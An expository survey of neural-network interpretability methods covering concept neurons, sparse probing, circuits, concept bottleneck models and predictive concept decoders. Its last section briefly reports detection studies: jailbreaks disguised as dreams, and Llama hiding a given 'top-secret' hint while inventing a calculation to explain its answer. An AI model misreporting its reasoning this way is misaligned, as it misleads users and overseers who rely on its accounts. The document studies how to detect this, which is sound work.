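Suppose someone claims that five neurons in a language model make up its "French" layer. Four things should then be true, and researchers can test each of them:

- *The set is small.* A classifier that reads only these five neurons should detect French about as well as one that reads the whole layer, and clearly better than one that reads five random neurons.
- *Its members have names that hold on new data.* Someone names each neuron after looking at one collection of text. Other people, or a model, then use the names to predict when the neurons will fire on a different collection.
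- *The set is sufficient.* If researchers fix every other neuron in the layer at its average value, the network should still handle French normally.
- *The network uses the set.* If they fix only these five neurons at their averages, the network should get worse at French but not at other languages. Fixing five random neurons should do much less harm.

Researchers should also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same structure but random weights. That copy has learned nothing about French, so any "French neurons" the procedure finds in it are false positives.

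Comparing chosen neurons with random ones is most informative for very small sets. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell two kinds of pattern apart, then kept only the neurons that best preserved the differences between the layer's activation patterns. Sets of 8 or 12 neurons chosen this way were clearly more accurate than typical random sets of the same size, but with 22 neurons there was almost no difference.

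The same network shows why a sufficient set of neurons may not be the only one. Half of its neurons responded to a limited part of the input, and the other half had weights that alternated between positive and negative across the whole input. Either half alone could separate the two kinds of pattern. Removing neurons can leave the threshold in the wrong place, which may have happened in Wong and colleagues' tests. To correct for this, Mele and colleagues refitted the constant in the output layer before they measured accuracy.

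Lee and colleagues describe network dissection, a standard way to test names for units in image networks. It compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area people have labelled as, for example, "head". If the unit highlights 100 pixels, the head covers 80 and the two share 60, the score is 60 divided by the 120 pixels they cover together, or 0.5. Later versions also allow names such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These fit better, but because there are many more of them, a unit is more likely to match one by luck.

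### How many matches does chance produce?

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. If each neuron fired at random, like a coin toss, on ten sentences, five of them in French, the chance that a given neuron would fire on all five French sentences and none of the others would be 1 in 1,024. About 14 neurons in each layer, or about 450 in the whole model, would therefore be perfect "French neurons".

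If the 14 neurons that matched perfectly by chance are tested on ten more sentences, the probability that any of them matches perfectly again is about 1.4%. Using more sentences from the start also helps, but only partly. With 100 sentences, half of them French, the best of the 14,336 random neurons would still be right on about 69. A researcher who chose that neuron and measured its accuracy on the same sentences would report 69%, though its true accuracy is 50%.

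Significance tests have the same problem. At the usual 5% threshold, about 717 of the 14,336 random neurons would have a "significant" relation to French. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of neurons, which here gives about 0.0000035. Testing 100 concepts would raise the number of comparisons to 1.4 million.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a text model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive. These correlations were individually weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

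However, a probe trained on the random network's activations also did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews, so testing on new data doesn't remove this effect. Only a comparison with untrained networks shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input alone. The comparison doesn't need many networks. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained network would beat all 20 random ones is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

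### Why networks spread concepts over several neurons

A language model has to recognise far more things than it has neurons. These include names, facts and a huge number of phrases like "social security", which means something different from "social" and "security" separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) argues that models do this through *superposition*, representing more features than they have dimensions.

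Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they respond to three phrases as follows, with invented values:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 | Neuron 2 − neuron 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "prime factors" | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "blood pressure" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| none of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we plot the two neurons' activations on a graph, each phrase has its own direction. "Social security" lies along one axis, "prime factors" along the other and "blood pressure" on the diagonal. Later layers can recognise all three, because each of the last three columns is highest for a different phrase. But neuron 1 fires for both "social security" and "blood pressure", and neuron 2 fires for both "prime factors" and "blood pressure", so nobody could give either neuron a sensible name by studying it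 in isolation.

Features that share neurons can interfere with each other. If "social security" and "prime factors" were both present, the neurons' activations would be (1, 1), which represents "blood pressure". This can't happen here, because a single word can't complete two of these phrases. Features that can occur together can also share neurons safely if they are rare, because two independent features that each appear in one text in 1,000 appear together in only one in a million. Graded features are harder to combine, because "blood pressure" at half strength would give the same sum as "social security" at full strength.

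This suggests that rare, mutually exclusive features, such as phrases, should share neurons, while a common and important feature, such as the language of a text, may have a dedicated neuron.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with *k*-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most *k* neurons. They studied seven models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of over 100 features, such as the programming language of a file or whether a person named in the text is alive, they collected examples with and without the feature. They trained a probe on each layer, starting with up to 256 neurons, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and refitted the probe until one neuron was left. They measured accuracy on examples held out from training.

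"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons in the early layers that respond to 21 compound words. For each one, it found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the full phrase from phrases that shared one of its words. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. No single neuron stood for "social security", but the sum of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from all the other word combinations observed. The weights in roughly the first quarter of the layers also had the pattern that the researchers expected from superposition.

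The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of text. One fired on French, another on documents from the US patent office, and a third on the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. In the smallest model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text, which is good evidence that the model used that neuron. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model probably has other neurons that do similar work, so a single neuron no longer carries the whole concept.

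Neuron names that fit the probing data were often too narrow or wrong. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of the times it fired. The rest were section headings, which were rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples. The "ice hockey player" neuron seemed to respond to Canada, while the other neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete responded to words about their sport in general.

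Some concepts needed many neurons. Probes that classified statements as true or false did badly with few neurons and improved as more were added, reaching 90% accuracy at about 1,024. For facts about people, such as their occupation, single neurons gave good probes in the larger models. These neurons may pass the tests for size and naming, but they fail the test for use, because removing them had very little effect on the models' answers about those facts.

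For programming languages and facts about people, larger models concentrated the concept in fewer neurons, but they did not for parts of speech or compound words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may also split a concept into finer ones. For example, it could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet, rather than one for all words in capitals. A probe for "capitals" would then need more neurons, even though each one would be easier to name.

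A probe can also score very well without finding a dedicated neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for neurons that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The average AUROC was almost perfect, at 0.988, but the text that activated each neuron most was almost never the phrase itself. This is because the phrases are rare. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 words, an AUROC of 0.988 means that, on average, about 1,200 other places in the text activate the neuron more strongly than the phrase does.

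### Do learned features make better probes?

If several neurons share each concept, a sparse autoencoder might separate the concepts and give each its own entry in the dictionary. A probe on those entries should need fewer examples and be more robust. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had been on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

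The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. For each task, they selected the dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a linear classifier to these entries, called an SAE probe. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. To make the comparison fair, they chose whichever method did best on validation data, then tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on test data.

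With plenty of training data, the user chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when there were very few examples or when one class was much larger than the other. In direct comparisons, they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

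How often SAE probes beat ordinary probes depended heavily on the baseline. When both read only the last token of a text, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of the tasks. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they did better on 19.6% of the tasks in a sample of 60. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens.

The names given to SAE entries need testing on new data. An entry for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase and not to its French translation. In another task, an entry that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

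SAE features may still be meaningful despite these results. A list of 16 features that does nearly as well as an ordinary probe, which could use all of the model's activations, might be worth having because it is readable. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a perfect list of the model's own features might help a probe only slightly. But the SAE features gave no advantage when examples were scarce, and they should have given some if they closely matched people's concepts.

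Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same 113 tasks with ordinary neurons. They kept only the most active neurons at each position and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. They compared these with the features of *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. Neurons matched or outperformed transcoder features on every model tested. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret at their strongest activations, but at weaker ones they responded to a more confusing mixture of things.

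### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for the neurons that produce a behaviour, whereas probing looks for neurons that track a concept. This directly tests whether the neurons are sufficient for the behaviour and whether the model uses them. The behaviour is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

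The search uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each neuron, the researchers multiply the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly the answer depends on that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "secretaries" and 0.5 for "secretary", and raising it by 1 adds 0.4 to the preference for "have", its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The neurons with the highest scores form the *circuit*.

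To evaluate a circuit, let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over test sentences. The researchers measure m with all the neurons working, with only the circuit working, with everything except the circuit working, and with none working. Neurons that are not working stay fixed at their average activation. Two measures follow:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

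completeness = (m(all except circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness tests whether the model still works without the circuit, so its ideal value is 0, despite the name. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 1 with no neurons, 3.9 with only the circuit and 1.1 without it. Then faithfulness is (3.9 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.97, and completeness is (1.1 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.03.

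On average over four kinds of sentence, about 200 of the model's almost 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures. The test fixes only neurons. The attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, keep running, so the 200 neurons are sufficient only in combination with those layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that several incompatible circuits can each reproduce the same behaviour, as happened with the two halves of the network that Mele and colleagues studied. In Llama, the low completeness value means that removing the agreement neurons substantially disrupted the behaviour. A second complete set elsewhere in the network should have kept it largely intact, so a full backup is unlikely.

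### Where to measure a neuron

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features, partly because of where researchers measured them. In Llama, the block that contains the neurons first computes 14,336 activations by applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes these into 4,096 outputs, which the block adds to the model's running representation of the text. Earlier work on circuits used the 4,096 outputs as its "neurons". Using the 14,336 activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness and completeness. Two Gemma 2 models showed a similar difference.

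The mixing helps explain this. Suppose a single neuron detects plural subjects, and the down-projection adds 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 times its activation to four outputs. A circuit traced before the mixing needs only that neuron, while one traced afterwards needs all four outputs, each of which also includes contributions from thousands of other neurons. In a real model, one neuron can affect all 4,096 outputs.

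The researchers hypothesise that the nonlinearity encourages individual neurons to take on their own roles, because it acts on each activation separately. The outputs don't pass through a similar nonlinearity. Later layers take weighted sums of them, so one could rotate the 4,096 coordinates and adjust the later weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Training therefore creates little pressure to align a concept with any particular output.

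Measuring in the right place removed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features, and a better way to estimate each neuron's importance removed the rest. Neurons are also part of the model itself. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so circuits made of its features need an extra error term that nobody can interpret.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and found further evidence that single neurons can represent concepts. In the late layers, features that were close copies of single neurons typically accounted for about half of all feature activations, and sometimes more. When they trained a second transcoder from a different random starting point, most of the features that appeared in both were such copies. But a model also seems to have concepts that no single neuron represents. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, three neurons responded to the word "red", but all three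 also responded to other things. Transcoder features that combined a few neurons isolated the colour better.

### Many small sets do not make one layer

The agreement circuit nearly passes the tests for sufficiency and use, but the task is narrow. The researchers chose its neurons using 300 sentence pairs per template and tested them on 40 new pairs from the same template, so the test sentences had the same structure as the ones used to choose the neurons.

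The count also includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it appears in the circuit. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, one neuron that responds to plural subjects appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The circuit therefore has fewer than 200 different neurons. However, the test can keep a neuron working at one word and fix it at its average at another, so the circuit depends on the word order of its template and isn't a set of neurons that one could leave switched on for any sentence.

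The neuron descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. Some neurons are easy to describe, such as one that fires on plural nouns in several languages. But for the neuron that responds to plural subjects, the automatic description mentioned the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers worked out its role by reading examples themselves.

In a second case study in the same paper, the neurons have clearer names, but the researchers selected them by hand. They found 257 neurons that were important for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. One "say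 a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The other 234 neurons presumably matter too, and most of the circuit remains unexplained.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe earlier work that traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. They found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

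Agreement, state capitals and addition each have a set of neurons that is tiny compared with the model. The searches treated each task separately, so they don't show how much these sets overlap. If 1,000 tasks used 200 neurons each with no overlap, they would use 200,000 in total, or over 40% of the model's neurons. Sparse heads on ordinary image networks had a similar problem, because different classes used different features.

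A concept bottleneck for birds uses the same 112 attributes for every species, so a person who has learned them can follow any of its decisions. Someone who has studied Llama's agreement neurons would still have to learn what its addition neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that even one reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and calls for better ways to group and describe them.

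## Can concepts discovered inside a network serve as its interpretable layer?

In the searches for neurons, researchers started with a concept or a task and looked for the parts of the network that matched it. With sparse autoencoders, they can first learn a dictionary of directions from the network's activations, then name its entries, and finally fit a head that predicts the answer from a few of them. If this works, the concept layer consists of features the network already had.

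A list of concepts written in advance may include some that no backbone could detect. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions. Features discovered inside the network avoid this problem, but they may have no sensible names.

### From a photograph to a prediction

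Rao, Mahajan and colleagues applied the reversed order to CLIP's image encoder in *Discover-then-Name* (2024). For a feature vector h, their sparse autoencoder computes a list of values z = ReLU(Eh), where E is a learned matrix. It then rebuilds the features as Dz, where D is the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ·Σⱼzⱼ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the features, and the second adds λ for each unit of activation. Suppose the other entries leave an error of size r along one entry's unit-length direction. If that entry has activation z, the part of the total that depends on z is (r − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = r − λ/2, or at zero if r is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.5 gets a value of 0.4, and a feature of strength 0.08 gets zero. The penalty therefore removes weak features and slightly understates the strength of the ones it keeps.

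One of their examples is a photograph of a ball pit:

1. *Discovery.* The autoencoder has learned its dictionary from a large general collection of images, without labels. The photograph strongly activates three entries, with values of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.06.
2. *Naming.* Each dictionary direction takes the name of the common English word, out of 20,000, whose CLIP text vector is closest. Here this gives "colourful", "fence" and "spheres".
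3. *Prediction.* A sparse linear head scores each class. With invented weights of 20 for "colourful", 5 for "fence" and 30 for "spheres", "ball pit" scores 1.8 + 0.45 + 1.8 = 4.05. If "playground" has weights of 10, 20 and 0, it scores 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7, and the model answers "ball pit".

The dictionary and its names stay the same for every task, so a new task needs only a new head. On ImageNet, the concept model reached 72.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and a linear head on CLIP's own features reached 73.3%. On photographs of scenes, both reached about 53%. The concept layer doesn't collapse into a single linear map because there is a ReLU between the dictionary and the head, which many post-hoc bottlenecks lack.

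The concept names were good enough to guide one kind of repair. Rao and colleagues trained a model with five concepts per class on photographs in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. When they kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water and from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land.

### What the later designs keep

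Three later designs all freeze the backbone and train a new head, but they differ in which parts of the network they reuse. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) built an "unsupervised" CBM that works with any backbone. De Santis and colleagues developed the Mechanistic CBM. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) selected a small part of a large dictionary.

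| Design | Where the concept values come from | Who names the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-name CBM | all entries of the autoencoder | the closest English word |
| Unsupervised CBM | similarity to each discovered direction, minus a threshold | a person, by hand |
| Mechanistic CBM | a new predictor trained on machine-made labels | GPT-4.1 |
| AnyBottle | a selected subset of the autoencoder's entries | an automated agent, ideally checked by a person |

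The unsupervised CBM of Schrodi and colleagues limits how many concepts each prediction uses. A sparse head alone doesn't do this, because different classes use different concepts. On ImageNet, the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts per photograph. The unsupervised CBM adds a gate that passes on max(0, sₖ − oₖ), where sₖ is the image's similarity to concept k and oₖ is a learned threshold. With the gate, the average fell to 21 of 3,000 concepts. Accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 80.9% for the original network and 78.1% for the label-free model. On bird images, the gate still let through 81 of 200 concepts.

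Schrodi and colleagues found their directions by factorising the activations, a method related to sparse autoencoders. They left most of the directions unnamed, labelling concepts for only ten ImageNet classes, and in one of their examples a concept's label is just a question mark.

The Mechanistic CBM uses the autoencoder mainly to suggest concepts. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that do not, and proposes a name. It then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or just over $400 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model.

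AnyBottle builds its list one concept at a time, guided by a "teacher", a small black-box network trained on the same frozen backbone. Each round predicts the teacher's scores from the concepts chosen so far. The method then looks at the images with the largest errors, finds the regions that the teacher relies on and the current concepts miss, and collects the dictionary entries that are active there. It adds the entry with the highest value of

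‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists entry j's values across all images and R holds the remaining errors. Suppose the errors on four images are 2, 2, 0 and 0. An entry with values 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 4/√2, or 2.8, while an entry with a value of 1 on all four scores 4/2 = 2. The method prefers the first because it is active only where something is missing. In a ten-class task, one round added an entry for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

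The final head learns to predict from any number of concepts, taken in the order they were selected, so it can stop early on easy images. It reached 90% confidence that one photograph showed a gorilla after two concepts, but took 14 to reach 95% confidence that another showed a polar bear.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used an average of 145 concepts and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. On two text datasets, with about 94 and 100 concepts, it came within 0.2 points of a teacher trained on the task. But dictionary entries chosen at random also came within 2.1 points of the teacher on the image datasets, with an average of 231 concepts. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network depends on the chosen features, just as it doesn't for random neurons in a wide layer.

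### Accuracy with the same number of concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared several designs at the same explanation length. For each image and class, they counted the fewest concepts that account for 95% of the total absolute contribution to the score. Unlike the effective-concept count of Srivastava and colleagues, this measure allows a class to have many concepts as long as each prediction uses few. The table shows accuracy at an average count of five, and mean accuracy over six settings from five to 30. The skin-lesion figures weight each lesion type equally.

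| Model | Birds: 5 | Birds: 5–30 | Skin: 5 | Skin: 5–30 | ImageNet: 5 | ImageNet: 5–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 64.3% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Concepts from an object detector | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 70.8% | – | – |
| Discover-then-name CBM | 48.1% | 66.2% | 42.5% | 53.6% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
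| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

With a limit of five concepts, the Mechanistic CBM scores between three and just over five points below the original network. The discover-then-name CBM does much worse, but the comparison is unfair because it requires a CLIP backbone, whereas most of the other models use networks trained on the task itself. The five-concept limit is also severe for a general-purpose dictionary. Without that limit, the same type of model reached 79.5% on ImageNet in its developers' own test.

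The Mechanistic CBM's limit of five concepts per prediction is an average, and other concepts can supply the last 5% of the contributions, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes the model as restricted to five. De Santis told MIT News that black-box models still outperform the method.

The number of concepts also affects whether accuracy is evidence for their names. On birds, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when the average number of concepts was between three and five. From about ten upwards, random words did about as well, so accuracy no longer supported the names.

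### Using the network's features or training new ones

The Mechanistic CBM does best in this comparison, but it provides weaker evidence about what the original network contains. Suppose an autoencoder entry responds to any red patch near the top of a picture, whether or not it is a bird's crown. GPT-4.1 is shown ten birds with red crowns, names the entry "red crown", and labels more photographs for that concept. The new concept unit then learns to detect red crowns. Like any accurate probe, it shows that the backbone's features contain enough information to detect them, but not that the network had a separate feature for them.

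De Santis and colleagues prefer to train a unit on a named concept because they regard a name given to an existing entry as a hypothesis that is hard to check. On new images, the units' average AUROC for predicting GPT-4.1's labels was 0.90 for birds, 0.81 for skin lesions and 0.89 for ImageNet. The concepts are therefore learnable, but some of GPT-4.1's labels may be wrong.

The other three designs give more direct evidence, because their concept values come from directions found in the backbone's activations. As with other conversions, though, the head is new, and the original network may not have used those directions. AnyBottle can also fine-tune the autoencoder so that the teacher gives the same answers from the reconstructed features, which fits the dictionary to the task.

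One useful check puts the rebuilt features back into the original network. De Santis and colleagues measure

1 − (L(rebuilt) − L(original)) / (L(zeros) − L(original))

where L is the original network's prediction loss with each kind of features. If the loss is 1.0 with the original features, 1.3 with the rebuilt ones and 7.0 with zeros, the score is 0.95. They used this score to remove rarely active entries, stopping before it fell by more than about 1%. A high score means that the dictionary as a whole preserves what the original head needs. It says nothing about whether any one entry has the right name.

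### Names that fit only the strongest examples

Naming methods usually rely on the images that most strongly activate an entry. Rao and colleagues asked people whether such images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name fitted. The autoencoder's entries did clearly better than CLIP's own neurons, but entries whose directions were far from any word in the vocabulary often had no consistent meaning.

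A limited vocabulary can also produce wrong names for consistent entries. An entry for arch bridges and another for suspension bridges were both named "bridge". When the researchers removed that word from the list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of these types. When the list included the more specific phrases, both entries got the right names.

GPT-4.1 isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but it makes other mistakes. De Santis and colleagues highlighted part of each image to show the model what an entry responds to. In images of skin lesions, they suspect the highlighting slightly changed how the surrounding skin looked, which led GPT-4.1 to name some concepts after skin tones. They also chose likely examples for labelling from the entry's strongest activations, usually the top 5%, so the labels give little information about what a weak activation means.

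AnyBottle's developers tested the descriptions of its text concepts. One language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, and another used the description to predict the concept's activation on new documents. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.47 for news topics and 0.53 for sentences from medical abstracts. The descriptions are informative, but a person who relied on them would often misjudge how active a concept was.

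Stammer and colleagues argue that concepts can be named more accurately when the list is short. An automated agent can edit images to test whether a concept depends on colour or shape, and a person can then check a few dozen names. This would be impractical for a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries.

### Entries that do nothing, and concepts that never appear

A good name doesn't guarantee that changing an entry will have the expected effect. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on all 65,536 entries of an autoencoder for CLIP. They scored readability by how closely an entry's activations matched CLIP's scores for a named concept. To test steering, they set one entry to a high value and asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, what a blank white picture showed. They then measured how close its one-word answer was to the entry's name.

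| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low readability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High readability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

"High" here means above the average for all entries, so the table doesn't show what share is good enough for practical use. Readable entries were only slightly more likely to be steerable than the others (about 49% versus 41%), so a readable name is a poor guide to whether changing an entry will work.

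The dictionary covered 96% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists made for ImageNet, even though the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet photographs. These figures may understate the dictionary's coverage, because each entry gets only its best-matching name. Still, a user who needs a particular concept can't count on finding it. AnyBottle has the same limit, since it can select only from concepts the autoencoder has learned.

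Almost all of the average improvement from Kulkarni and colleagues' concept-bottleneck autoencoder comes from discarding poor entries, leaving about 30,000, rather than from adding units for missing concepts. With LLaVA, removing the poor entries raised the readability score from 0.154 to 0.238, and adding the new units raised it only to 0.244. One measure of steerability rose from 0.198 to 0.263 after the removal, then fell to 0.261 after the addition. The new units were more readable (0.323) but less steerable (0.231) than the retained entries. They are still useful to someone who needs those particular concepts, but they learn from CLIP's scores, so as evidence about the original network they have the same limits as the Mechanistic CBM's units.

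### Do discovered concepts match the ones people choose?

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare the concepts an autoencoder finds with those in a concept bottleneck by treating both as sets of directions. The vectors a model can build by adding directions, but never subtracting them, form a cone. With directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, it can build (3, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), but it can't build (0, 1), which would require subtracting (1, 0). If an autoencoder has found the concepts people care about, its cone should contain the bottleneck's directions, and building each of them should take only a few of the autoencoder's directions.

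They compared trained autoencoders with random ones, using a concept bottleneck on the same backbone as the reference. These are the results for ResNet-50, where 1 is the highest possible value for every measure:

| Measure | Birds: trained | Birds: random | ImageNet: trained | ImageNet: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen concepts' values predicted from discovered ones (R²) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
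| Overlap between the most active concepts | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of individual entries to chosen concepts | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Share of the chosen directions that the cone covers | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

A weighted sum of the discovered entries can recover most of the chosen concepts' values, but individual entries rarely match individual concepts. On the bird data, even a random dictionary predicts the values well, so little of the high R² there comes from what the autoencoder learned. The ImageNet results are better evidence that training matters. Random directions have the highest coverage because they spread out widely, so Rocchi and colleagues warn against using coverage alone.

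The low similarity scores also require careful interpretation because they average over all the discovered entries, most of which need not correspond to anything on the chosen list. An autoencoder could have a perfect entry for every chosen concept and still score low if it had many other entries.

The list of discovered concepts also isn't unique. Small changes in an autoencoder's size, sparsity or initial weights can produce very different dictionaries of concepts that reconstruct the activations about equally well. A discovered concept layer is therefore one possible description of the network's features, and it depends partly on choices made by whoever trained the autoencoder.

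### Predictive concept decoders

A concept list can also help people understand a model without becoming part of it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a pair of networks to answer questions about the language model Llama 3.1 8B. An *encoder* takes activations from a middle layer and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A *decoder*, a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights, receives only these concepts and a question in plain English, such as whether the model is using a shortcut.

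The first stage of training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Since the encoder never sees the third piece, it must learn concepts useful for many purposes. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users.

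Huang and colleagues argue for training such tools end to end because researchers can check predictions of a model's behaviour against what the model does. These checks provide a training signal without anyone having to define a good explanation. Earlier automated tools used general-purpose language models to form and test hypotheses, so those models' abilities limited the results. A specialised tool could keep improving with more data.

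The results partly bear this out:

- *Jailbreaks.* These are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases. Every other method in the comparison, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30%.
- *Secret hints.* Llama received the answer to a question about a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the answer, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often.
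- *Planted concepts.* The researchers added a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than Llama did.

However, the concept list sometimes reduced performance. On another type of jailbreak, removing the list and giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled its success, and the best result on secret hints also came without the list. The concepts' readability improved with training up to about 72 million tokens and then levelled off. With more data, ordinary sparse autoencoders that kept 50 active entries overtook them, and an autoencoder's dictionary also contained closer matches for the planted concepts. But when an autoencoder replaced the encoder, the decoder answered questions about users poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together matters.

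The list can also be hard to read. It can contain up to 256 concepts, 16 for each of 16 tokens, and some have odd descriptions. In one case where Llama inferred that the user was a man, the relevant concepts were for the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder may draw the right conclusion from these, but it is itself an eight-billion-parameter network, and nobody can follow how it does so.

People can at least compare the decoder's answers with the concepts it received. When Llama refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually to protect the user. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to law was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also covers full stops and future events. A comparison with harmless requests would show whether the concept has anything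 to do with refusing.

An error in comparing decimals provides firmer evidence. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Read as dates, 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier research found that suppressing Llama's date neurons corrects the error, so the concepts here point to something that affects the model's answer.

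## Do language models reason through a small set of readable representations?

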